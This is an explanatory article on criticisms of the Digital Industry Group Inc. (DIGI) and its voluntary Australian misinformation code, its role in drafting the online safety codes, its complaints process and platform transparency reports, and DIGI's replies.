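# Criticisms of DIGI and platform self-regulation in Australia, and DIGI's replies

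## What DIGI is and how its codes work

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is a trade association that represents large technology companies in Australia, including Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok. It lobbies for them and also writes and administers codes of practice on how digital companies should deal with false information, scams and harmful material on their services. Critics object to DIGI doing both. They argue that the codes are weak and optional, that an industry should not write its own rules or judge complaints about them, and that DIGI uses the codes to hold off binding law. DIGI replies that flexible codes encourage companies to take part, protect speech and privacy, and work alongside government. The dispute began in February 2021, when DIGI launched its misinformation code. It was still unresolved on 25 November 2026, when Australia passed the Digital Duty of Care, a law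 that makes online services responsible for protecting users from serious harm.

### Members and roles

In its newest membership list, from a submission on national cultural policy dated 9 June 2026, DIGI (2026) named thirteen companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, TikTok, Snap, Pinterest, Discord, Twitch, Spotify, Yahoo, eBay and HelloFresh. DIGI (2025) listed the same thirteen in a cyber security submission dated 5 September 2025. On 1 March 2024, DIGI (2024) still listed X (formerly Twitter) and Linktree as members, but not HelloFresh or Pinterest. The 2024 and 2025 submissions both call all the listed companies "founding members", including the newcomers, so the phrase seems to mean a class of membership rather than the companies that set DIGI up.

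DIGI describes itself as a non-profit association "that advocates for the interests of the digital industry in Australia". In the cultural policy submission, for example, it argued that content quotas are not feasible on services that tailor what each user sees. On its home page in March 2026, DIGI said that it works only on issues its founding members share, never on the interests of a single company.

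DIGI's second role is making codes. The same home page mentions three sets: the Online Safety Industry Codes, the Australian Online Scams Code, and the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation (the misinformation code). DIGI also administers the misinformation code. It keeps the text, publishes the companies' yearly reports, runs the reviews and takes complaints.

Three other bodies are involved in the dispute. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the federal media and telecommunications regulator, monitors the misinformation code and reports to the government on it, but cannot enforce it. The eSafety Commissioner, a separate regulator, registers and enforces the online safety codes. Reset.Tech Australia, a policy and research organisation formerly called Reset Australia, has been DIGI's most persistent critic. Search Engine Journal covered its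 objections when the misinformation code came out.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

Much of the dispute is about what kind of rule a code is. Suppose a user reports a post to a platform and the platform ignores the report.

Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. The rules cover only companies that join the scheme, and breaking them carries no fine or other legal penalty. A user can complain to the platform, and then to any body the industry has set up to run the scheme. That body may criticise the company or expel it.

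Under co-regulation, industry bodies write a code and a regulator decides whether to register it. Once the code is registered, the regulator has statutory power to enforce it. If the code requires platforms to answer user reports, a user whose report is ignored can complain to the regulator, which can investigate and seek a penalty. How quickly the platform must answer, and what counts as an answer, still depend on wording that industry proposed.

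Under direct regulation, parliament or a regulator sets the duty whether or not the industry agrees. The user again complains to a public authority, but the authority judges the platform's failure to respond by a standard that the state wrote.

So a voluntary code and a registered one could have identical wording and still leave the user in quite different positions. The misinformation code is voluntary. ACMA (2024) describes the arrangements as self-regulatory, and so does DIGI's discussion paper for the 2025 review, according to the library record in APO's *Digital Industry Group Inc*. The government tried to move misinformation into co-regulation, but its bill failed at the end of 2024. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) has pointed out that this left DIGI's code as the only instrument in the field.

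### Where the misinformation code came from

The code began in December 2019, when the Australian government asked the major platforms to set out, in a voluntary code, what they would do about disinformation and how they would signal to users which news was credible. The request was part of the government's response to the Digital Platforms Inquiry, in which the competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, had examined the power of search engines and social media and their effect on news. ACMA then published a position paper to guide the drafting.

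DIGI took on the job and commissioned the Centre for Media Transition at UTS to research disinformation and how other countries regulate it. It published the resulting discussion paper in October 2020. At this stage, ACMA called for the code to cover misinformation, which people may pass on innocently, as well as deliberate disinformation. UTS (2025) recalled ACMA's position when DIGI reopened the question of scope in its second review.

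DIGI launched the code on 22 February 2021. *Global tech firms in Australia launch anti-disinformation code* (2021), a Reuters report published in The Star, attributed the launch to government pressure and named six companies behind it: Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, TikTok and Redbubble, an online marketplace for printed goods. The government was also trying to make Facebook and Google pay for news at the time, which was a more heated dispute. Adobe and Apple signed the code soon afterwards.

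Paul Fletcher, then communications minister, said the government would watch whether the voluntary code worked. ACMA was to report on the platforms' efforts within months of the launch. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in *The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* that mandatory regulation might follow.

### How the misinformation code works

The definitions decide most of what the code can reach. In the original text, DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021), content counts as misinformation if it meets three conditions together:

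- it is verifiably false, misleading or deceptive;
- users of digital platforms propagate it;
- its spread is reasonably likely to cause harm, whether or not anyone clearly intends that.

Disinformation has the same first and last conditions as misinformation, but it spreads through "inauthentic behaviours": spam, automated accounts, and other deceptive or bulk activity meant to influence what people discuss or share online. The code distinguishes the two by conduct, which a platform can observe more easily than intent, although people commonly explain the difference as one between a lie and an honest mistake.

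The 2021 text also defines "harm" narrowly, as a threat that is both "imminent and serious", either to democratic processes such as voting or to public goods such as health, public safety, the environment and the protection of vulnerable groups. A false post the day before an election saying that polling day has moved from Saturday to Sunday is misinformation if a confused voter shares it, and disinformation if a network of fake accounts spreads it. A made-up story about an actor's divorce falls outside the code because it threatens neither democratic processes nor public goods.

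The code also does not apply to private messaging, email or business software. Signatories (the companies that have chosen to adopt it) need not act on satire, good-faith educational content, material that an Australian government has authorised, political advertising, or news from publishers with a published editorial code. An item of this kind loses its exemption if a signatory decides that it is clearly being spread as disinformation. Signatories may also go further under their own policies.

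DIGI arranged the commitments as seven objectives with ten outcomes beneath them. Each new signatory fills in a form to nominate the commitments it accepts. On the 2021 form, "Yes" is already printed beside only two measures.

| Objective | What a signatory undertakes | Compulsory in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards against harm | Measures that aim to reduce the spread of misinformation and disinformation, and users' exposure to them | Yes |
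| | Published policies on what it prohibits or manages; tools for users to report breaches; general information on how it responds to reports | No |
| 2. Advertising | Policies that aim to cut off advertising income and other payments for disinformation | No |
| 3. Security of services | Action against fake accounts, bots and similar conduct | No |
| 4. Informed users | Help for users in judging sources and finding other ones | No |
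| 5. Political advertising | Openness about who is behind political advertisements | No |
| 6. Research | Support for good-faith independent research | No |
| 7. Public reporting | An annual report on progress | Yes |

Even the compulsory safeguard leaves companies a wide choice of measures. The code gives thirteen examples, including labelling false content, demoting it, suspending inauthentic accounts and paying fact-checkers, but a signatory does not have to adopt any particular one. The measures it adopts should be proportionate, and the code lists ten factors for judging this, including the severity of the harm, the size of the business, whether the platform profits from the content, and the need to protect free expression and privacy. Signatories also do not have to delete lawful content merely because it is false, or mark users' posts as true or untrue. In the code's opening pages,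 DIGI argues that platforms differ too much for one set of measures, and that governments should not compel companies to remove lawful speech solely because someone alleges it is false.

A company joins the code by signing it, and then has three months to nominate its commitments. It should briefly explain any optional commitments it turns down. A signatory "is not bound to comply with commitments it has not nominated." It can later drop a single commitment or leave the code by notifying DIGI.

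Every signatory must give DIGI an annual transparency report on its progress, which DIGI publishes. The 2021 template covers the company's business context, its approach to false content, how it measures its own performance and, "if available", data on trends in Australia. An outside expert now reviews the reports before publication. According to DIGI's *Transparency reporting*, Hal Crawford reviewed the earlier rounds and wrote guidelines for the companies, and Shaun Davies reviewed the fifth set, which DIGI published in May 2025 with data for the 2024 calendar year. ACMA also reads the reports, and a large part of its oversight role is promoting openness about what signatories do.

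The 2021 text of the code also let users appeal to a complaints facility if a signatory had failed to act on a complaint that it had breached the code. The facility would not rule on whether a particular post should stay up, so the user in the polling-day example could not ask it to have the post removed. The user could complain that the platform had failed to provide a promised reporting tool, but only if the platform had nominated that commitment. Signatories also agreed to work out a process for removing a company that does not comply. A sub-committee of signatories' representatives and independent members was to meet every six months to check on progress.

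DIGI has changed the code since 2021. The original schedule called for a review after a year and then every two years. DIGI held the first in 2022, which strengthened several parts of the code, and opened the second on 30 September 2025. The latest changes oblige platforms to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and formally support election integrity, according to a DIGI statement in June reported in MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026).

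As of November 2026 the code has seven signatories: Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. MLex listed the same seven in June, and DIGI (2025) listed them and Adobe in September 2025. Twitter, now X, was one of the original six signatories but is no longer one. Joining DIGI and adopting the code are separate decisions, although MLex calls the seven signatories DIGI's "members". Redbubble has signed the code but is not on DIGI's June 2026 membership list. Seven of the thirteen companies on that list (Discord, eBay, HelloFresh, Pinterest, Snap, Spotify and Yahoo) have not signed. The code would have little relevance to some of them, such as HelloFresh, which sells meal kits, but Snap and Discord carry a great deal of material that users make and share.

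### Codes with legal force

DIGI also helped to write the online safety codes, but these are mandatory. Industry bodies drafted them under the Online Safety Act 2021 to deal with illegal and age-restricted material. DIGI was one of five associations behind the second group, the Phase 2 codes, which aim to keep pornography and other age-inappropriate material away from children. The other four represent mobile carriers, telecommunications companies, electronics suppliers and the games industry. The codes take effect six months after the eSafety Commissioner registers them. The Commissioner can then investigate breaches and "impose significant penalties", according to the associations' announcement in Medianet (2025). A company in an industry covered by a code cannot opt out by declining to sign or by sending DIGI a notice of withdrawal. DIGI's main role in this system of co-regulation is to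 help draft the codes.

The Digital Duty of Care goes further, to direct regulation. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists among the bill's main provisions protection from seriously harmful material, special protections for children, risk assessments, and processes for complaints and disputes. The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026) reported that the law replaces "existing online codes" with a general requirement to deal with harmful content proactively. That description fits the online safety codes, which are based on the Act that the bill amends. It fits the misinformation code much less well, because that code never had a statutory basis and companies can keep following it for as long as they choose.

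## Is the voluntary misinformation code too weak?

People who call the misinformation code weak usually make three claims: companies choose whether to join it and what to promise, its definition of harm and its exclusions leave out a great deal of misinformation, and the yearly transparency reports do not show whether the companies' measures work. If all three are right, the code cannot assure the public that platforms are dealing with the problem, even if some of them are. The third claim has the best evidence. The first has turned out to be only partly true, and DIGI has partly addressed the second.

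### Joining, choosing and leaving

On the day the code came out, Reset.Tech Australia published *Big Tech's 'Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation’ is both pointless*, in which executive director Chris Cooper called the code "limp, toothless, opt-in". Cooper argued that platforms' algorithms promote disinformation because it keeps users engaged, so acting on it costs the companies money. He said companies would therefore choose the provisions that suited them and pull out if those provisions started to hurt them. He wanted an independent regulator with the power to audit algorithms and issue fines.

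DIGI argues that platforms vary too much for uniform rules. Cooper called this argument "self-serving nonsense" and replied that governments manage to regulate aviation and pharmaceuticals. The reply has some force, since a law can set different requirements for different kinds of company. DIGI also has a point, because a search engine and a marketplace for printed T-shirts need different measures against false content. But this is a much stronger reason to let companies choose their methods than to let them choose whether to have any obligations.

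DIGI's better argument is that flexibility gets companies to sign. DIGI said in *Consultation opens on review of the Australian Code of Practice* (2025) that it had lightened the reporting requirements for smaller platforms in 2022 to encourage them to adopt the code. ACMA had suggested much the same that year. But the code had eight signatories in July 2022 and has seven now. Flexibility may have helped keep Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the code, which matters a lot given their size, but it has not brought in the services that worry critics most. In 2023 Reset.Tech Australia named Telegram and the video site BitChute as known channels for false content that had never signed.

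Europe had more success with a voluntary code. In its submission to DIGI's first review, ACMA (2022) noted that the EU's strengthened 2022 code had attracted a much wider range of signatories than the 2018 version, including advertising bodies and fact-checkers. But large platforms have a legal incentive to sign the European code that they lack in Australia. The EU's Digital Services Act, then forthcoming, lets them cite their work under the code as evidence that they are reducing risks, which lowers their chance of trouble with regulators.

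Cooper's other fear, that companies would commit only to the easy provisions, has mostly not come true. Companies can now commit to eleven outcomes under the code. According to ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2025), a summary of the regulator's fourth report, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had accepted all eleven; Redbubble and Twitch had accepted ten, Apple seven and Adobe five. In 2022 ACMA had pressed for an "opt-out" framework, in which commitments would apply unless a company declined them, but this would now change little for the largest signatories.

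Signatories' freedom to leave the code has mattered more. Adobe is no longer a signatory, and neither it nor DIGI seems to have publicly explained why. Adobe still takes part in a similar European code, under which it filed its *Report March 2026* (2026). One guess is that Adobe left the Australian code because it was a poor fit. Adobe's main contribution is technology that records where an image came from and how it was edited, and ACMA observed in 2022 that this work did not fit easily within the code's scope, which centred on search engines and platforms that host users' posts.

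### How soon and how certain must the harm be?

The 2021 version of the code covered false content only if it threatened harm that was "imminent and serious". ACMA objected to the word "imminent". If hundreds of accounts claim, year after year, that electoral officials rig the count, no single post is likely to cause serious harm next week, but together the posts may persuade many people that voting is pointless. Years of false claims about vaccines could cause harm in the same gradual way.

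DIGI replied that slow, cumulative harm is hard to foresee. A moderator looking at one post cannot easily tell whether it will contribute to a loss of trust five years later, and a company that acted on every such possibility would interfere with a lot of ordinary argument. This is a real difficulty for individual posts, but less so for a claim that keeps coming back after fact-checkers have rejected it many times. ACMA also pointed out that the code allows responses in proportion to the harm. A platform that misjudges a slow-moving rumour may only have labelled the post or shown it to fewer people.

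In its 2022 review, DIGI first proposed clarifying that harms can accumulate into a persistent threat. ACMA supported this but also wanted the imminence test removed. DIGI then changed the wording to "serious and credible", so a threat no longer has to be imminent, though there must still be good reason to believe in it. In its second report, in 2023, ACMA treated the new definition as a positive step, according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports ‘not working’*. The 2022 review also added an outcome on openness about recommender systems (the software that decides what each user sees) and an optional commitment to deter advertisers who repeatedly place misleading ads.

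The original complaint about timing is therefore out of date, but *Submission to the 2025 Review of the Australian Code of Practice* (2025), held in the University of Sydney's repository, criticises the definition on different grounds. It argues that the code mixes up two kinds of harm that need different policies. The first is harm to a person who sees dangerous content, such as a fake cure, and the second is the gradual decline of information quality for everybody. A threshold that a moderator applies post by post suits the first kind well enough, but probably not the second, however it is worded.

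### Private messages and other exclusions

The code excludes private messaging, and DIGI proposed in 2022 to keep that exclusion. It argues that platforms would have to scan messages to find false content, and that this would invade users' privacy.

Among messaging services, ACMA wanted the code to cover only those that "facilitate large-scale group messaging", where one person can reach a very large audience. DIGI's privacy argument is weaker for groups like these, and it does not apply to every measure, because a platform can limit how often users forward a message or how many people can join a group without reading any messages. Scanning would still be a serious problem on encrypted services. Three years after the 2022 review, DIGI listed the review's main improvements and did not include messaging.

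ACMA also considered the exemption for news unnecessary and asked DIGI to remove it. If DIGI kept it, ACMA wanted it worded more narrowly so that disreputable outlets could not claim it.

In the same submission, ACMA noted that many of the actions companies had reported were against content the code did not cover. The companies' own policies went further than their commitments under the code, which is to their credit but makes it hard to identify what the code contributed. ACMA found "limited evidence" that the code was influencing platforms' decisions.

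### Reset.Tech Australia's test of 99 posts

In August 2023, two months before Australians voted on whether to create an Indigenous advisory body called the Voice, Reset.Tech Australia checked whether three signatories were enforcing their own rules on election misinformation. It published interim results in its *Response to the Exposure Draft Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation)* (2023) and reported more fully in *Functioning or Failing?*.

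The researchers collected 99 posts with false or misleading claims about the electoral process, by searching and by looking through accounts they already knew. Typical posts claimed that officials had stolen ballots, that the referendum was illegal, or that its result was fixed in advance. Independent fact-checkers had already rejected these claims. The researchers watched the posts for a week to see what the platforms would do unprompted. Then they reported each one through its platform's ordinary reporting tool and watched for ten more days.

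| Platform | Posts | Gone before reporting | Gone ten days after reporting (total) | Newly labelled (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Facebook | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the end, 91 of the 99 posts were still online. One further Facebook post had carried a label from the start. Reset.Tech Australia concluded that the results strongly suggest platforms "do not implement the measures they commit to under the DIGI Code".

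The researchers reported 74 posts on Facebook and X, and none disappeared or gained a label afterwards. But the sample was small and hand-picked, partly from accounts the researchers already regarded as problematic, so it cannot show how often platforms miss such content in general. The researchers also could not tell whether TikTok or the users had taken down the eight missing videos.

The test also measured only whether posts were removed or labelled. Facebook's policy for claims of this type was mainly to reduce their reach after a fact-checker had reviewed them. TikTok's policy included keeping unverified claims about election outcomes out of its main recommendation feed. Either company could have done this without outsiders noticing. X's policy was that it "may" label or remove misleading claims, so doing nothing was arguably consistent with it. This defence would hardly reassure a critic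 of the code, because it means that a signatory can keep a promise while doing nothing visible about any of fifty false posts.

At the time, DIGI generally defended the code by saying that it focuses on outcomes and gives companies reasons to be open. DIGI (2023) described it as a "dynamic self-regulatory tool" that the association kept strengthening. On that view, a company's performance depends on its systems as a whole, so a test of 99 posts cannot show how well it performs. But outsiders had few ways to run a bigger test. X had closed the data access many researchers relied on, and was suing a group that studied harmful content on its service.

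A later survey covers user reports more broadly, though less precisely. In ACMA's *Majority of Australians encountering misinformation online* (2025), 23% of adults said they had reported their most recent encounter with misinformation to the platform, up from 20% a year earlier. Among those who knew the outcome, 30% had heard that the content did not break the platform's rules, down from 52%. Platforms may have been upholding more reports, but the survey relies on users' own judgement of what is false, and the outcome figures exclude people who never learned what happened.

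### What the transparency reports show

A company with good systems could settle much of this by publishing good data. ACMA has asked for such data from the start and has kept raising the gap across its five reports to government. In the first, in June 2021, it found that the building blocks of effective self-regulation were not yet in place. By mid-2022 DIGI had set up a complaints facility, new governance arrangements and reporting guidelines. ACMA welcomed these changes, but wanted companies to explain how their measures reduced harm and to name the internal metrics they used to track progress.

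The second report, in 2023, found that the transparency system was "not operating effectively". The third, in September 2024, found "minimal if any improvement" in companies' written explanations and called the limited progress disappointing, as InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again* reported. ACMA planned to work out a reporting framework with the platforms, according to the web page for its *Third report on digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements* (2024).

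ACMA's later reports were slightly more positive. In its fourth report, ACMA (2025) credited most signatories with modest improvements. In its fifth, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, ACMA found that most of the seven signatories now supplied a substantial proportion of Australian data, but it still saw gaps in standard metrics and in the comparability of the figures.

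For its fourth report, ACMA counted the datasets in each 2025 transparency report, meaning separate sets of figures such as the number of videos a platform had removed. The count shows both progress and gaps in reporting on Australia, since readers can learn almost nothing about the country from global totals. Google supplied 60 datasets, of which 45 (75%) were specific to Australia, compared with 5 of Meta's 10 and neither of Adobe's 2.

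A single year's figure cannot show whether things are improving, so ACMA also counted datasets with at least three years of data. Google, Meta and TikTok had none. The eight companies had 170 datasets in total, of which 117 were Australian. Only 27 of the Australian datasets covered at least three years, and 25 of those came from Microsoft and two from Redbubble. For most of what the other six companies measured, readers would have had to piece together any Australian trend from old reports, if that was possible at all.

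Even data that covers several years can be hard to interpret. ACMA charted how much misinformation several platforms removed in Australia between 2022 and 2024. Meta's figure fell from 91,000 to 9,700 and then to 350. TikTok's rose from 15,702 to 28,511, then fell to 20,954. Meta's figures alone don't show whether false content almost vanished, Meta got better at stopping it early, or Meta largely stopped removing it. Some platforms attributed their declines to better moderation. Readers can't check that without knowing how much false content people still saw, which removal counts don't measure.

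Other figures in the fourth report also fell. Brookes reported in *Big tech's platform fact checking 'stalling' in Australia* that about 3 million fewer items on Facebook and Instagram in Australia, counting reshares, carried a warning from fact-checkers in 2024 than in the year before. Brookes linked ACMA's concern to Meta and Google pulling back from working with outside experts to verify information.

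DIGI reads the reports more favourably. DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) described platforms as "doubling down", with investment in AI detection tools, new partnerships and labels for AI-generated content. According to MLex, DIGI's June 2026 annual report listed millions of fake accounts blocked during 2025, though DIGI conceded that inconsistencies remained. These activities are real, and the public would know less about them without the code, but the reported information mostly measures effort. A platform can block more fake accounts because it has become better at finding them or because more people are creating them.

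Europe's first code, which Reset.Tech Australia regards as the model for DIGI's, had the same problem. In 2020 the European Commission found that it could not properly assess that code's impact, because it depended on platforms' willingness to share data and had no meaningful performance indicators. The EU later gave vetted researchers a legal way to get platform data, while the Australian debate about reporting is still over what companies will volunteer.

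### The proposal to drop misinformation

While ACMA was asking for more, DIGI asked in its discussion paper for the 2025 review whether the code should be narrowed to cover only disinformation. In the polling-day example, the narrower code would still cover a network of fake accounts spreading the wrong date, but not the confused voter who passed it on.

In October 2025, UTS set out the paper's arguments for and against the change. In favour of it, DIGI said that judging content is complex and subjective, especially on contested political subjects. The arguments against it were that intent is hard to determine, that a broad code can adapt as circumstances change, and that the wider scope makes companies more accountable. DIGI (2025) also linked the review to the withdrawal of the government's misinformation bill the year before, when public debate had exposed the tension between protecting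 democratic processes and allowing open political argument.

The timing of the 2025 review looked suspicious to some because large platforms were cutting back on fact-checking. Sunita Bose, DIGI's managing director, denied that the platforms' recent moves had driven the review. Her denial has some support, since DIGI had scheduled regular reviews from the beginning and in 2022 expected the next one in 2024, so the review was if anything late. However, the schedule does not explain why narrowing the code was on the agenda, and companies that were already doing less about misinformation had an obvious interest in weaker commitments.

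The Centre for Media Transition at UTS opposed taking misinformation out of the code. It argued that platforms will keep acting against some misinformation whatever the code covers, so common industry standards should govern what they do, rather than each company's discretion. This also partly answers the free-speech concern, because platforms already remove and rank users' posts under their own rules, and the change would leave that power in place while reducing what companies have to disclose about it. The centre preferred a code that held platforms to account for how their algorithms spread content, with less emphasis on removal. It also wanted DIGI, which had asked whether common metrics were achievable at all, to develop more meaningful measures of progress.

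Notley, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, objected on more practical grounds. Once ordinary users have shared a false claim across several platforms, it is very hard to tell whether it began as a mistake or a campaign, and it can do the same damage either way. DIGI could answer that the code judges conduct, not intent, but Notley and colleagues added that it is usually unclear whether a post belongs to a coordinated effort. A platform may have evidence about coordination that outside researchers lack, and a narrower code would require it to disclose less.

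Their surveys also suggest that the public wants more action. About 80% of adults thought that misinformation on social media needs addressing, and 8% disagreed. Of those who wanted action, 91%, or roughly 73% of all adults, thought platforms should monitor, label and remove misinformation. Users seem unlikely to do this job well themselves. When the researchers tested more than 2,000 adults on verifying information online, only 3% passed, and about 40% of those who had said they were confident scored zero. Public support does not resolve DIGI's concern about who should decide what is false on contested subjects, but it makes a narrower code harder to present as a response to what Australians want.

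Submissions closed on 3 November 2025. DIGI promised updates on next steps on its consultation page, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), but a copy of the page from March 2026 gave no outcome. The changes DIGI described in June 2026, on algorithms, AI labels and elections, all add to what signatories must do. There is no known public decision on whether misinformation stays in the code.

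## Should the industry write the rules and judge complaints?

DIGI decides whether misinformation stays in the code, and it also wrote the discussion paper and ran the consultation. Critics see a conflict of interest in arrangements like this, because the platforms fund DIGI and are subject to the rules it makes. Their criticism covers both DIGI's system for judging breaches of the misinformation code and its role in drafting the online safety codes. The complaints system has produced a ruling against a DIGI member, but DIGI's rules let few complaints reach that stage. For the online safety codes, the public's main protection has been the eSafety Commissioner's power to refuse a draft.

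### How a complaint proceeds

DIGI opened a public complaints portal in October 2021, eight months after it launched the code, and appointed an independent committee to oversee possible breaches. Suppose a user sees a post giving the wrong polling day:

1. The user reports the post to the platform, whose decision is final because DIGI does not take complaints about single posts.
2. If the platform seems to be breaking a promise under the code, the user can fill in DIGI's complaint form.
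3. DIGI decides whether the complaint is eligible.
4. The complaints committee considers eligible complaints, and can ask the company for information and documents.

Many complaints could fail at the third step. Reset.Tech Australia's *Misinformation and Disinformation Will Not Be Combatted With Industry Codes* (2024), a briefing prepared with help from lawyers, sets out DIGI's terms of reference, which divide eligible complaints into "material" breaches and others, usually about optional commitments. In *Digital platforms complaints process a positive step* (2021), ACMA welcomed the portal and the committee but worried about treating the two groups differently, and said the committee might need a wider remit. DIGI now says on its website that it accepts only complaints that a signatory has "materially breached" its commitments.

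Two other checks do not depend on complaints. The outside reviewer of the transparency reports tries to verify the companies' claims. If the reviewer cannot verify one, the administration committee, made up of signatories' representatives and independent members, must be told. The company then has to correct its report or explain in writing why it disagrees, and DIGI publishes the explanation. That could embarrass a company that had exaggerated. But Reset.Tech Australia understood the reviewer's job to cover only claims that anyone could check from public information. If so, a reviewer can confirm that a platform has a policy against fake accounts, but not that it removed as many as it reported.

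### X's missing reporting tool

A few weeks before the Voice referendum in October 2023, X removed the channel for users to report electoral misinformation, although it had signed up to the relevant requirements of the code. Reset.Tech Australia contacted X and complained to DIGI. The complaint was still open when Australians voted, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Legislative interventions on misinformation and disinformation* (2023), which summarises a discussion among 15 experts that Reset.Tech Australia had convened. The complaint led to X's removal as a signatory later that year.

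The decision against X is the best evidence that DIGI's system can act against a powerful member. X had helped to launch the code and belonged to the association that set up the complaints process. If the process existed only to protect members, the complaint would probably have failed. The breach was unusually easy to prove, though, because anyone with an account could see that the reporting option had gone.

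The sanction is harder to defend. Voters needed a way to report false claims about voting in those weeks, and the code gave nobody the power to order X to restore one. X's removal from the code came too late for the referendum and also released X from its remaining commitments, including the annual transparency report. Expulsion may deter a company that wants governments to see it as responsible, but it is a weak threat to one that no longer minds being outside the code.

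X also remained a member of DIGI. In a submission dated 1 July 2024, more than six months after the expulsion, DIGI (2024) still named X among its founding members. DIGI broke no rule by keeping X, but it still represented a company that had been expelled from DIGI's own code.

### Meta's warning labels

Reset.Tech Australia's other complaint was about Meta's statement in its 2023 transparency report that it puts warning labels on "content found to be false" by outside fact-checkers.

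Meta labels a Facebook post if a fact-checker rates it false, for example because it claims that officials threw away ballots. But Meta may not label another user's post that makes the same claim in different words. Reset.Tech Australia argued that Meta's sentence suggested otherwise. Its survey research indicated that people more often took the sentence to mean that Meta labelled all content repeating a debunked claim, not just particular posts.

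The complaints committee dismissed the complaint on 15 April 2024. Reset.Tech Australia says this was because it had not provided evidence that the statement was "materially false".

Reset.Tech Australia objected that this standard was too high. Australian consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading people, even unintentionally, and the courts ask whether a company's conduct as a whole tends to lead people into error. Reset.Tech Australia argued that "materially false" in DIGI's terms could mean much the same thing, with "materially" excluding only trivial errors. The committee's decision suggested a stricter test, under which a transparency report could arguably mislead the public and still comply with the code. Reset.Tech Australia did not claim that Meta had broken consumer law.

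Meta's sentence is literally true if "content" means the particular items that fact-checkers reviewed, so the committee had some basis for its decision. It could also have considered the survey weak evidence. But DIGI's terms give an example of a material breach that includes false statements "express or implied", and Reset.Tech Australia was alleging an implied falsehood, so the objection seems right on that point.

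No known fact suggests that the committee favoured Meta. A panel of outsiders could have reached the same result by applying the same terms. DIGI wrote those terms and decides which complaints the committee sees, so the members' independence answers only part of the conflict-of-interest charge.

Complainants must also build their case from public information or their own research, because the committee can ask a company for documents only once it has an eligible complaint. In 2023 ACMA noted the low number of complaints and questioned whether the public knew about the complaints facility. Reset.Tech Australia thought the difficulty of making a complaint was putting people off. Both explanations are plausible, but a publicity campaign would fix only the lack of awareness.

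### Proposals for better judging

The Centre for Media Transition focused on the gap between reporting a post and complaining about a breach of the code. Its submission to DIGI's second review (UTS, 2025) proposed that the code cover reports that a platform fails to resolve at the first attempt, and that DIGI and the signatories develop internal and external ways of handling them. The user who reported the polling-day post could then pursue the matter further if the platform rejected the report.

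A trade association would make a poor judge of whether individual political posts are true, which is a reasonable argument for DIGI's present rule. But it is a better argument for having an outside body judge them than for having nobody judge them.

The centre also urged DIGI to resist a proposal to treat the administration committee as purely advisory. The centre wanted the committee to keep oversight of the scheme, with public members chosen through an open process and paid for their work. These measures would make the committee harder for DIGI to ignore but would not let it impose fines.

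### From industry draft to enforceable code

Under the Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner starts the process for an online safety code by sending industry bodies a notice that asks for a code for their section of the industry and sets out what it must achieve. The associations draft the code and ask the Commissioner to register it. If the Commissioner is satisfied that it contains "appropriate community safeguards" and registers it, the code becomes enforceable, with fines of up to $49.5 million, according to the associations' announcement in Medianet. A Commissioner who is not satisfied can write a binding standard instead.

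DIGI and the Communications Alliance, a telecommunications association, led the first round of drafting, which covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. The Act allows as little as 120 days for drafting, and the Commissioner gave the industry six months, but the work took 20 months. Companies and the regulator argued at length over how far services should go to proactively detect illegal material.

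Six of the eight draft codes took effect. In 2023 the Commissioner refused the other two, which covered "relevant electronic services" (including email and messaging) and "designated internet services" (websites and apps that fit no other category).

DIGI blamed the design of the Act. It argued that the two categories were so broad that no single set of measures could satisfy the Commissioner's requirements for every service in them, and that it was hard to work out who should represent a catch-all category in the drafting. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A florist's website and a file-storage service do pose very different risks, but DIGI also described a "considerable gap" between what the Commissioner expected on detection and what industry thought realistic, which was a disagreement about how much companies should have to do.

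The Commissioner then wrote standards for both categories. The standards were in force alongside the six codes by March 2026, according to an eSafety statement in Medianet. Binding rules for these services were therefore possible, although companies may still think the rules don't suit some of the businesses they cover.

### Who should hold the pen?

Reset.Tech Australia's roundtable concluded that industry drafting lowers standards even when a regulator has the final say. In its view, companies begin with the lowest standard they can defend and "negotiate" until the code is just good enough for the regulator to register, so the regulator spends its effort improving a weak draft instead of starting from a strong one. The Human Rights Law Centre paper argued that this had happened with the online safety codes, whose protections for children it considered far weaker than those in codes written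 by regulators or legislators, and weaker than what companies were already doing.

The refusals give each side some support. They show that the Commissioner did not approve codes automatically, which is important to DIGI's case. They also show that industry's final offer for two of the eight sections fell short after 20 months of work. The refusals cannot show whether the six registered codes are weaker than codes the Commissioner would have written alone.

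The roundtable participants also objected to private companies without democratic accountability deciding how to balance rights. Rules on harmful content affect free expression, privacy, health and voting, and the participants thought industry drafters tended to concentrate on free speech and neglect the rest. For misinformation, Reset.Tech Australia wanted ACMA to be able to skip the industry code and set a standard immediately, because in its view companies had already had several years to get the code right.

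DIGI's main defence is that services differ in what they can technically and legally do, and the people who run them know which duties would work. The first round had more than 285 industry participants, and DIGI called the result "a considerable co-regulatory achievement". It predicted that, once the two standards were finished, Australia would have the most comprehensive rules on seriously harmful material of any liberal democracy. The Commissioner also had very broad discretion over registration, so industry could not approve its own work.

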